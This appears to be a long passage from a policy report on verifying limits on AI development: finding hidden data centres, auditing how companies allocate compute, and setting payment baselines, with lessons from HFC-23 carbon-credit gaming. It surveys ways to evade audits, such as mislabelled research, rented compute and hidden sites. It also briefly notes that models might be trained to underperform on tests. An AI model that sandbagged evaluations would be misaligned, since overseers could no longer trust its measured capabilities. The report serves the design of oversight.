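| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

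The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes from a single open project, Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to settle the matter, since a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Cooling towers become economic between 5 and 10 megawatts, which suggests that the limit is in the upper part of the range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at a given size but can't show that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may well have better methods.

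Electricity records provide a separate check. Data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive. A steady load of 10 megawatts isn't enough to identify a data centre, as the table shows, but analysts can compare electricity data with satellite images and investigate the buildings that look suspicious in both. They need help from utility companies, which a hostile government could forbid.

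Other physical signals are less useful for a search. The heavy traffic between training chips stays inside the building, so nobody outside can intercept it. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to scan a country. Inspectors should also look for undeclared chips inside declared buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of data centres to help rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear facilities. They also recommend asking the suppliers of specialised data centre components about their customers.

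An owner who deliberately conceals a site can weaken most of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also say concealment needs much more research. A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence that a company hasn't built a large undeclared data centre in the open, but much weaker evidence that a government willing to pay for secrecy hasn't hidden one.

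### Could a state hide a data centre under the sea?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden on the seabed. Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts, whereas Teague and colleagues estimate that the frontier cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts.

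Teague and colleagues find that powering and cooling an undersea data centre would be manageable, since submarine cables already carry much larger loads and the sea removes the heat. Maintenance would be far harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land can replace a part or reseat a cable, but current undersea designs have to come to the surface for repairs. A state could instead install many spare parts and connections, but this would take a lot of money and time. Teague and colleagues think that only a well-resourced state would attempt this, and only if it cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

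An underwater cluster might be very difficult to find once it was running. Its heat would usually disperse before it warmed the surface enough for a satellite to detect. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometres, so they would usually have to be placed in the state's territorial waters. Ships' generators and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so identifying the source would probably require a sonar survey of the seabed.

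A verifier has the best chance of finding an underwater data centre while it is being built. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Analysts can watch the shipyards by satellite and track the ships. They would miss a cluster that the state had finished before monitoring began, although visits by repair ships might reveal it later. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible, but that states are comparatively unlikely to use them to evade an agreement because hidden sites on land would be easier to build and maintain. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it searching for sites on land.

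### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a hidden project can reveal it even if the building is well disguised. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers and strong incentives to use them. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Safety may matter more than money to someone in an authoritarian state, so Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

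An agreement that pays for reductions could fund such awards from the money held in escrow, though this is an inference and not part of Scher's proposal. If an informant exposed a hidden site before any of the $400 million had left escrow, the payer could give the informant 10–30% of it, or between $40 million and $120 million, and keep the rest. But because the payer saves money whenever an accusation succeeds, it may be too willing to believe a weak one, so the verifier should judge the evidence instead.

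Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a hidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Governments would presumably choose loyal people and watch them closely, so both figures are too high. Small sites are therefore harder to find through insiders' reports as well as by satellite.

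Verifiers can also interview the people most likely to know about undeclared chips and data centres. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview those of greatest concern. He also proposes international search warrants, modelled partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, so although the treaty is a precedent for including such a clause, it offers little evidence that verifiers could rely on it.

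Intelligence agencies will search for undeclared chips and data centres whether or not the agreement mentions such searches. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own satellites and other "national technical means", and forbade interference with them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. Scher warns that AI research appears harder to detect than the weapons programmes these agencies have looked for, because research needs relatively few chips and only the chips and data centres have a noticeable physical footprint.

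### How much a hidden site could train

The danger of a missed site depends on the limit the recipient has accepted. If a hidden operator achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, compared with the 50% assumed for the declared sites, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At that rate, the operator reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in about a month.

| Ceiling on a training run | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach it | Hidden H100s that could reach it in a year |
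|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 80,000 |

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 80 hidden chips could break within a year. No satellite search could rule that out, so a certificate that no such run took place anywhere in the country would have to depend almost entirely on chip accounting and informants. The same is true of the 10²⁵ ceiling in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. At 10²⁶, the hidden site would be close to the size that satellites can find if nobody disguises it. Two other proposals set the ceiling at 10²⁷, which would take about 80,000 chips to break within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might conceal that many, but hiding them would be a very large and risky project.

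### Why smaller sites will matter more

These figures will become less reassuring over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models under any fixed ceiling. Scher and Thiergart used a 2024 estimate that efficiency was improving about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. If that rate continued, the verifier would have to lower the ceiling tenfold about every two years to keep out the same models, and each reduction would move the minimum violation one row up the table. A certificate for an old ceiling would still be accurate, but it would protect the payer less and less.

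Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. Satellite searches depend on a site's power and cooling, so each new generation of chips lets a site hold more computing capacity while staying below the 10-megawatt limit. After two years at that rate, a site just below the limit could contain about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

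A developer could also divide a training run among many sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the limit. They expect a government would accept a cost 30% higher than for a single site. Slow connections between sites are becoming less of an obstacle. Import AI (2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind called Streaming DiLoCo, in which the sites exchange only part of the model at a time, keep training during the exchange and send the numbers at lower precision.

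Splitting the run does not reduce the total number of chips. The developer still has to obtain 100,000 of them without leaving a gap in the accounts, and has to staff 20 secret sites instead of one. This is a strong reason to prioritise chip accounting over searching for buildings. Even ordinary phones and computers are not an easy substitute, because nobody could assemble enough of them in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

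Small experiments are harder to detect. According to Scher, about half the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at scale usually requires larger experiments, which makes serious research somewhat easier to detect. Still, no verifier could certify that a country had stopped all research on algorithms.

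The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after two years, it needs less than six months, because both countries have continued to add computing capacity. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism applies to any pause that lets chip stocks grow. An amount of hidden computing capacity that the payer could tolerate at the first instalment might therefore be too large by the last.

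### Stating what might still be hidden

A certificate should state the largest undeclared capacity that the evidence leaves possible, rather than claim that a country has no hidden chips. The sources on AI verification don't describe such a certificate, but a verifier could calculate the figure from the accounts and check it against the search.

In the running example, suppose sales records show that the state acquired 106,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors count 100,000 at the declared sites and confirm that the owners have scrapped another 3,000, so 3,000 are missing. Intelligence agencies can't rule out that smugglers brought in up to 5,000 more. The certificate would state that as many as 8,000 H100-equivalents might be operating undeclared. The satellite search wouldn't lower this figure, because it could miss a single site holding all 8,000. If 50,000 were missing, a search that found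 nothing would make it less likely that they were all in one place.

The payer can compare the 8,000 with what it is paying for. In a 90-day quarter, that many chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The evidence would therefore support a claim that no hidden run begun that quarter exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a claim that none exceeded 10²⁵. Over a full year the same chips could just reach 10²⁶, so the verifier has to add up the hidden capacity across certificates. If the payer is buying a reduction in total training, the certificate would guarantee a reduction of only 12,000 chips, because the state may have started up all 8,000 hidden chips when it switched off the 20,000 declared ones.

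A recipient that wants a better certificate can help reduce the uncertainty by producing disposal records for the 3,000 missing chips, opening suspicious buildings without waiting for a formal demand, or letting the verifier interview the people who bought the hardware. If it accounted for all 3,000 chips, the possible hidden capacity would fall to 5,000 and the guaranteed reduction would rise to 15,000.

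## How can an auditor check that a company has cut its AI research?

To check that a company has cut its capabilities research as agreed, inspectors need to know what its chips are doing and why, even if they have found every chip the company uses.

### Why limit how compute is used?

A company that switches off half its chips loses the revenue they could earn. If it moves them from research to serving customers, it keeps earning revenue from them, so a payer can probably offer it a smaller reward. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. IFP proposes a similar shift, but only once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions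 on compute, or on using AI to automate research, as the most representative proposals so far for slowing AI.

Limiting research compute also slows the search for better algorithms, which would mostly continue under a cap on training runs alone. Developers would then build up a stockpile of unused ideas, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". They could apply all of these ideas at once when large training runs resumed, and China or someone else could steal them in the meantime.

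Inspectors have to judge what compute is used for as well as how much is used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things that can be verified now or soon, but the amount is much easier to verify. An hour on an H100 chip uses about the same electricity whether the research is meant to make a model safer or more capable, and often it is meant to do both. For instance, training a model to check its own answers may make it more reliable and also better at mathematics.

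### How compute disclosures would work

The most detailed method comes from two members of the AI Futures Project. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company regularly publishes a breakdown of its compute use and an independent auditor checks it. They illustrate the idea with a company that moves most of its compute out of capabilities research:

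| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. If the company's total compute doesn't grow, that is a cut of about 70%. Real companies may start from a lower figure. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put inference at roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half or more by July 2026. A company that uses half its compute to serve customers can't be using 66% for capabilities research, so a fall to 20% would be a smaller cut.

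To produce the breakdown, the company first logs every job its chips run and the chip-hours each one takes. An entry for customer use includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. A research entry includes the person responsible, the code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. AI agents can now launch experiments themselves, so without these links a large research project might appear in the log as a short exchange between an employee and a chatbot.

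The company then converts its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can affect whether it meets its target. For example, a company might have 50,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, and do all its capabilities research on 15,000 of the newer ones. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes up 20% of the company's compute. If each counts as three, it takes up 22.5%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is about ambiguities like this, which companies can exploit. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates, and a payer would be wise to fix the rates in the contract before the first measurement.

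Next, people and AI systems classify each job. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its "non-capabilities" compute in ways that substantially improve capabilities. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, however, and an auditor would still need a rule for borderline cases.

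A recent investigation shows how much work the classification might involve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, but remained unsure whether to believe the AI's reports. A frontier company could easily produce more text than that in two weeks, so the auditor would have to read a sample and have people check some of the AI's classifications.

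The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. An inflated estimate could hide research, although power meters would help to detect this. Counting idle chips also makes it easier for a company to lower its research share by buying more hardware. For example, it could go from 24% to 20% by buying a fifth more chips and leaving them idle. A payer could prevent this by excluding idle chips from the total.

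Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, together with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were going to mislabelled capabilities research, the chance that the sample would include none of it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the company writes the descriptions, so this is better at catching careless labelling than deliberate lies.

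False reports should carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen would start by including the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers. Fines under that law reach only $1 million, which wouldn't deter a company expecting a $100 million tranche, so Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with greater liability, such as the company's financial statements. Executives might still lie, or employees might deceive them, but Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who faces liability to check the figures carefully before signing.

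Finally, the auditor verifies the disclosure. The AI Futures Project imagines auditors having access like that of privileged employees, so that they can confirm that work labelled as customer inference really is customer inference. Auditors could also compare the company's total with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, including rented compute. Such estimates might expose a very large omission, but they are too rough to show whether a company is at 20% or 24%.

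### Does every limit need these disclosures?

Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching chips off depends on verified disclosures, even if the limit never mentions compute. One of his examples is an internal deployment lag, a rule that a company must wait some months before using a new model for its own work. An auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs used the new model, and that the company wasn't having a customer do research with it and send back the results. These checks would be of little use if the company had machines the auditor didn't know about. Rules that require safeguards have the same weakness, because a company could disable the safeguards on hidden machines.

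The argument is that auditors must know about all of a company's compute and what the company uses it for. The first requirement is hard to dispute, because a company with hidden machines could evade almost any rule.

An auditor can check some limits without classifying research by its purpose. Under a halt that requires every working chip to serve outside customers, an auditor doesn't have to decide whether an experiment is about safety, because any experiment is a violation. A cap on the number of chips doesn't require classification either. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of narrower claims that developers might prove, such as that certain chips run only inference, or that training follows agreed code and data. An auditor could check these claims without asking what the work is for.

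An auditor could also measure the models themselves. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this measure could help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity reflects how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. An auditor could track it without counting chip-hours. But a company might keep its best model out of the tests, and the auditor would need to know about all the compute that could have trained such a model to rule this out. The AI Futures Project also thinks companies might train models to underperform on tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

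The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify a company's compute allocation without auditors if the government imposed harsh penalties, although it would prefer to have auditors as well. The company would still have to declare its allocation so that whistleblowers had a figure to contradict.

Lifland describes his confidence as medium and says the disclosures needn't be public. In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) are also more cautious about limits that don't restrict compute, and they call the disclosures "highly desirable" for those limits. A payer that wants the simplest audit could therefore choose a halt or a chip cap. If it wants to pay for a lower research share, someone will have to classify the research.

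### Where the figures can go wrong

Dean and Larsen's diagram marks seven kinds of attack, five of them on the logging system. They are most worried about the other two, misclassified research and compute outside the company, partly because both can occur without anyone explicitly lying. A manager under pressure to reach 20% will naturally label borderline projects in whichever way helps reach it.

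A company could label capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most AI research to mix the two, and expects a regulator to find them very hard to separate because the company knows far more about its own work. Dean and Larsen's broad definition would count mixed projects as capabilities research. That makes cheating harder, but it may leave little genuine safety research to fill the 11% in their example, and so encourage companies to relabel capabilities work.

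Even honest safety research could noticeably advance capabilities. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumed that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as adding 5% to capabilities research. At the same rate, the 11% in Dean and Larsen's example would add about two percentage points to the 20% target.

The AI Futures Project's preferred solution is to make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then pay for it alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so the auditor would only have to check that the work was published. One drawback is that companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which could make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a small requirement, such as 5% of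 compute, and raise it if the research proved to be mostly about safety.

A company can cut research on its own chips and continue it on rented ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the frontier developers, so there is plenty to rent. Dwarkesh Patel reports that an H100 rented for roughly $17,000 a year on the spot market in July 2026. At that price, renting 4,000 of them for a quarter would cost about $17 million, far less than a $100 million tranche. The large, secure clusters that developers prefer cost more, and Patel puts one of Google's rentals at about twice the spot price.

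An auditor can look for payments for rented compute in the company's accounts and ask cloud providers to confirm them, but a subsidiary or business partner might be renting it instead. The problem is worse if the audit covers only one country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026 came from remote access to data centres abroad. A US rule issued that month requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. These data centres must now keep customer records, which could also help an auditor if the licensing authority agreed to share them.

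A company can train its models on the text they produce for customers. It could also buy training data that another firm generated with those models. In both cases, the compute would appear in the log as ordinary customer use, which takes up just over half of the total in Dean and Larsen's "after" example. If a tenth of that customer use fed into training, rather than the 1% of all compute shown in the table, the true capabilities share would be about 24%. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor could check whether they comply by looking at the datasets listed for each training run, provided the list was complete.

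A company could hide research in unlogged chip-hours, just as it could hide a training run, and auditors can check for unlogged chip-hours the same way they would at any declared site. But even a complete log may not show what some jobs were. Some customers require zero data retention, so the company keeps no copy of their text, and an auditor can see how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

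### What a 6% error means for a payment

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under significant pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure. They reached that figure by argument, and no published trial appears to have tested it. In the blog version, they say that they published relatively quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". A payer should therefore treat 6% as something auditors might achieve after practice, particularly since a large reward would increase the pressure to cheat.

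An estimate of how much research a company could still be hiding depends on how the separate errors combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could hide two percentage points of research through mislabelling, two through rented compute, one through customer data and one through gaps in the log. If these were independent accidents, some would cancel out, and the typical combined error would be about three points. A company that wants to mislead the auditor will push them all in the same direction, so the auditor has to allow for six points.

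The contract must also specify what the 6% is a percentage of. Six per cent of a measured 20% is only about one percentage point. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, the more cautious reading, a company that reports 20% could be at 26%.

On that reading, a company at 24% might well pass a 20% target. If it has 100,000 H100-equivalents, it is using 24,000 for capabilities research when the payer has paid for a limit of 20,000. If the full $100 million depends on reaching 20%, the company has a strong incentive to hide the extra 4,000, while a company that honestly reports 21% gets nothing.

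A gradual reward reduces both problems. The payer could divide the $100 million evenly over the 46 percentage points between 66% and 20%, or about $2.2 million a point. Hiding four points would then earn the company less than $9 million, about half the cost of renting 4,000 H100s for the quarter. The company might still cheat because it wanted the research, but the reward would no longer give it much reason to.

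Alternatively, the payer can keep a single target and add a margin. To be confident that the true share is no more than 20%, it would pay only if the auditor measured 14% or less. This protects the payer, but an honest company would have to cut its research by another 6,000 H100-equivalents because the audit was imprecise.

The two approaches also work together. The payer could add six points to whatever the auditor measures and pay only for the reduction that remains:

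| Share the auditor measures | Highest likely true share | Reduction from 66% | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 30 points | $65 million |
| 20% | 26% | 40 points | $87 million |
| 14% | 20% | 46 points | $100 million |

Under this scheme, the company gains from a better audit. If more access cut the error from six points to three, a company measured at 20% would receive about $93 million instead of $87 million without reducing its research any further.

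The same six-point error matters more when the limit is lower. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. With that error, a company under the cap could use 40% more compute for capabilities research than allowed. The AI Futures Project's suggested minimums leave only 5% for capabilities research, so the possible error would be larger than the whole allowance. At that level, a payer might do better to ask for a full halt, because the auditor would no longer have to decide which research counts.

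## Against what baseline should a reduction be measured?

Even a perfect measurement of a company's research share would show only how the company uses its compute now. To pay for a reduction, the payer also needs to know how the company would have used its compute without the deal, which nobody can observe. A simple ceiling, such as 20,000 H100-equivalents, avoids this problem because an auditor can check whether the company exceeds it without needing a baseline.

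Schemes that pay for cuts in greenhouse gases have faced the same difficulty for more than twenty years, and they apply three tests that a ceiling doesn't need. The baseline must be accurate, the reduction must be additional (it wouldn't have happened without the payment), and the activity must not have moved somewhere else (displacement, or leakage). The AI cases below are inferences from that experience.

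### How a recipient could be paid for nothing

A company can inflate its baseline by acquiring chips shortly before the baseline date. The payer in the running example offers $400 million for switching off 20,000 chips for a year. At Patel's spot price of about $17,000 per chip per year, a company could rent 20,000 H100s for the three months in which the verifier measures the baseline for about $85 million. It could then return them, report a reduction of 20,000 chips and collect the $400 million without changing its normal research. Buying chips costs more, but a company that was going to buy them anyway loses little by doing so a few months early.

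Rewarding a state for retiring obsolete chips raises a problem of additionality. Suppose a state's oldest machines count as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and their operator has already decided to scrap them because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. At the example's price, the state would receive $200 million for a reduction that would have happened anyway.

It is harder to say whether a fall in a company's research share would have happened anyway. Patel's figures on OpenAI's spending suggest that OpenAI was already moving towards inference. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that several frontier developers feared they had bought too little compute to meet customer demand. A developer in that position might cut its research share without any reward. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) suggests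 that at least one developer sells less inference than customers would buy, because it values the compute more for research. Such a developer would probably not cut its research share without a reward, which would have to exceed the value it placed on the lost research.

The date of a decision can be better evidence of whether a reward prompted it than the recipient's own account. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examines a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in which countries with emission targets could sell each other credits from individual projects. Thirty Ukrainian gas-network projects began between 2003 and 2006, but most received their first official endorsement under the scheme only in 2012. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the prospect of credits very probably played no part in the decision to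 start them. A party rewarding limits on AI development could similarly ask for budgets and purchasing plans dated before the talks.

Displacement can occur even if the recipient switches off every chip it promised to. At the spot price, a company could replace all 20,000 with rented chips abroad for about $340 million, continue its research, and keep $60 million of the reward. Other developers can also use the freed chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI gave up 20,000 rented chips, the owners could lease them to a competitor the next day. The contract therefore has to require that the chips stay off, not just that the recipient stop using them.

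### A falling share of a growing total

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company gets the full reward or none of it. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, while its total compute doubles every six months, the growth rate Gan assumes in his model. After a year, the company has 400,000 H100-equivalents and uses 80,000 of them for capabilities research, up from 66,000. Its research compute has risen by about 21%, even though research takes a smaller share of the total.

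| What the contract measures | Baseline or limit | After a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 66% | 20% | Cut of 70% |
| Absolute cap at the starting level | 66,000 | 80,000 | 21% over the cap |
| Projected baseline, with the same growth and no cut in share | 264,000 | 80,000 | Cut of 70% |

Under an absolute cap, the company would pass the first three quarterly checks, with about 28,000, 40,000 and 57,000 H100-equivalents in research, and fail the fourth. It would exceed the cap after a little over ten months without breaking its promise about the share. By the end of the year, it would have to reduce the share to 16.5% to stay at 66,000, or to 5% to stay at 20,000, the level right after the cut.

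All three results are correct answers to different questions. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress for models of a given capability. On that assumption, after a year the company's research would be about 10% faster than at the start with the agreement, and 100% faster without it. That difference might satisfy a payer who wants to buy time, but a payer who believes current research is already too fast would have paid and still seen it speed up slightly.

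Research compute ends the year above its starting level only if total compute grows more than 3.3-fold, and real growth rates are close to that. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, a rise of about 3.2-fold during 2025. At that rate, the company's research compute would end the year 4% below where it began. But these figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so computing capacity probably grew faster.

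A projected baseline also requires a growth forecast, and the recipient benefits if that forecast is too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that developers' compute will grow more slowly as larger build-outs take longer. Suppose the contract assumes that a company's total compute will double every six months, but a chip shortage means it takes a year to double. If the company leaves its research share at 66%, it uses 132,000 H100-equivalents for research, half the projected 264,000. The payer would then owe it money for a 50% reduction, even though the company had changed nothing.

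Pollution markets have a similar distinction. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) notes that programmes which award credits for reductions don't cap total emissions, so emissions can still rise as the economy grows. Under cap-and-trade, the regulator fixes the total and firms trade allowances within it. The paper proposes capping computing for inference but not for training, so its scheme wouldn't limit capabilities research. Its warning about credits still applies to any AI agreement that pays for a lower share.

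### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

The best-documented failure of a baseline involves HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol's rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could destroy the gas, earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and sell the credits to buyers in industrialised countries.

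Credits for destroying HFC-23 were worth far more than the destruction cost. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. The German research institute Öko-Institut puts the technical cost at existing projects below €0.10. Nineteen projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all CDM credits.

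A factory could therefore profit from making more waste. *Note on AM0001*, a review by a technical panel of the UN climate body (UNFCCC), gives a range of 1.4 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. A plant that made 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant would earn about 164,000 credits at a waste rate of 1.4% and 351,000 at 3%. At €10 a credit, the plant would earn nearly €1.9 million more at the higher rate.

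The officials who wrote the rules foresaw this. They capped the refrigerant production that could earn credits at each plant's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004, and capped the waste rate at the plant's lowest annual rate in that period or 3%, whichever was less. The caps limited the abuse but didn't end it. The UN panel found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached the cap on volume, which suggests that credits, rather than demand for refrigerant, determined how much they made. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it.

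Some evidence points the other way. The UN panel observed that average waste rates appeared to be falling, and that plants have an ordinary commercial reason to reduce them because producing HFC-23 wastes fluorine. Carbon Pulse reports that a study by the research organisation Resources for the Future (RFF) found that some plants had increased production while the baseline was being set and received too many credits, but that others received too few. The two errors may have cancelled out across the programme. An AI payer with only one or two recipients can't expect errors in different contracts to offset each other.

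Two Russian chemical plants provided something close to an experiment. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, the scheme that also covered the Ukrainian gas projects. At first they used the CDM's caps for HFC-23, but in June 2011 they changed their calculation method and removed the caps. Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste generation rose abruptly to unprecedented levels just as the plants became able to earn credits for the extra gas. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, not higher production. The same happened with sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas the plants made. Of the credits issued for the periods without safeguards, 28–33 million (66–79%) were excessive.

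The timing is strong evidence that the plants responded to the reward, though it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Anja Kollmuss as saying that the researchers couldn't prove fraud.

Regulators eventually tightened the rules. The CDM's board suspended its HFC-23 method in 2010 and then considered lowering the maximum waste rate from 3% to 1% or 1.4%, according to the campaign group CDM Watch (2011). UNFCCC's *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001* describes a later compromise, under which the rate would be 1%, or 1.2% for plants that also destroyed the gas from production lines that earned no credits. In November 2011 the board adopted rules that cut the number of credits by two-thirds, according to *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), a statement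 by EIA, a campaign group that wanted the credits abolished.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned the use of HFC-23 credits in the European Union from January 2013, apart from a short transition for 2012 emissions. It also banned credits from plants that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, because the credits were causing production to shift from European factories to factories abroad that could earn them. A body that rewards limits on AI development could cause the same kind of displacement if it paid one country's data centres to keep research below a limit and developers moved their customer work there to help those data centres qualify.

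### Norway's payments to Guyana

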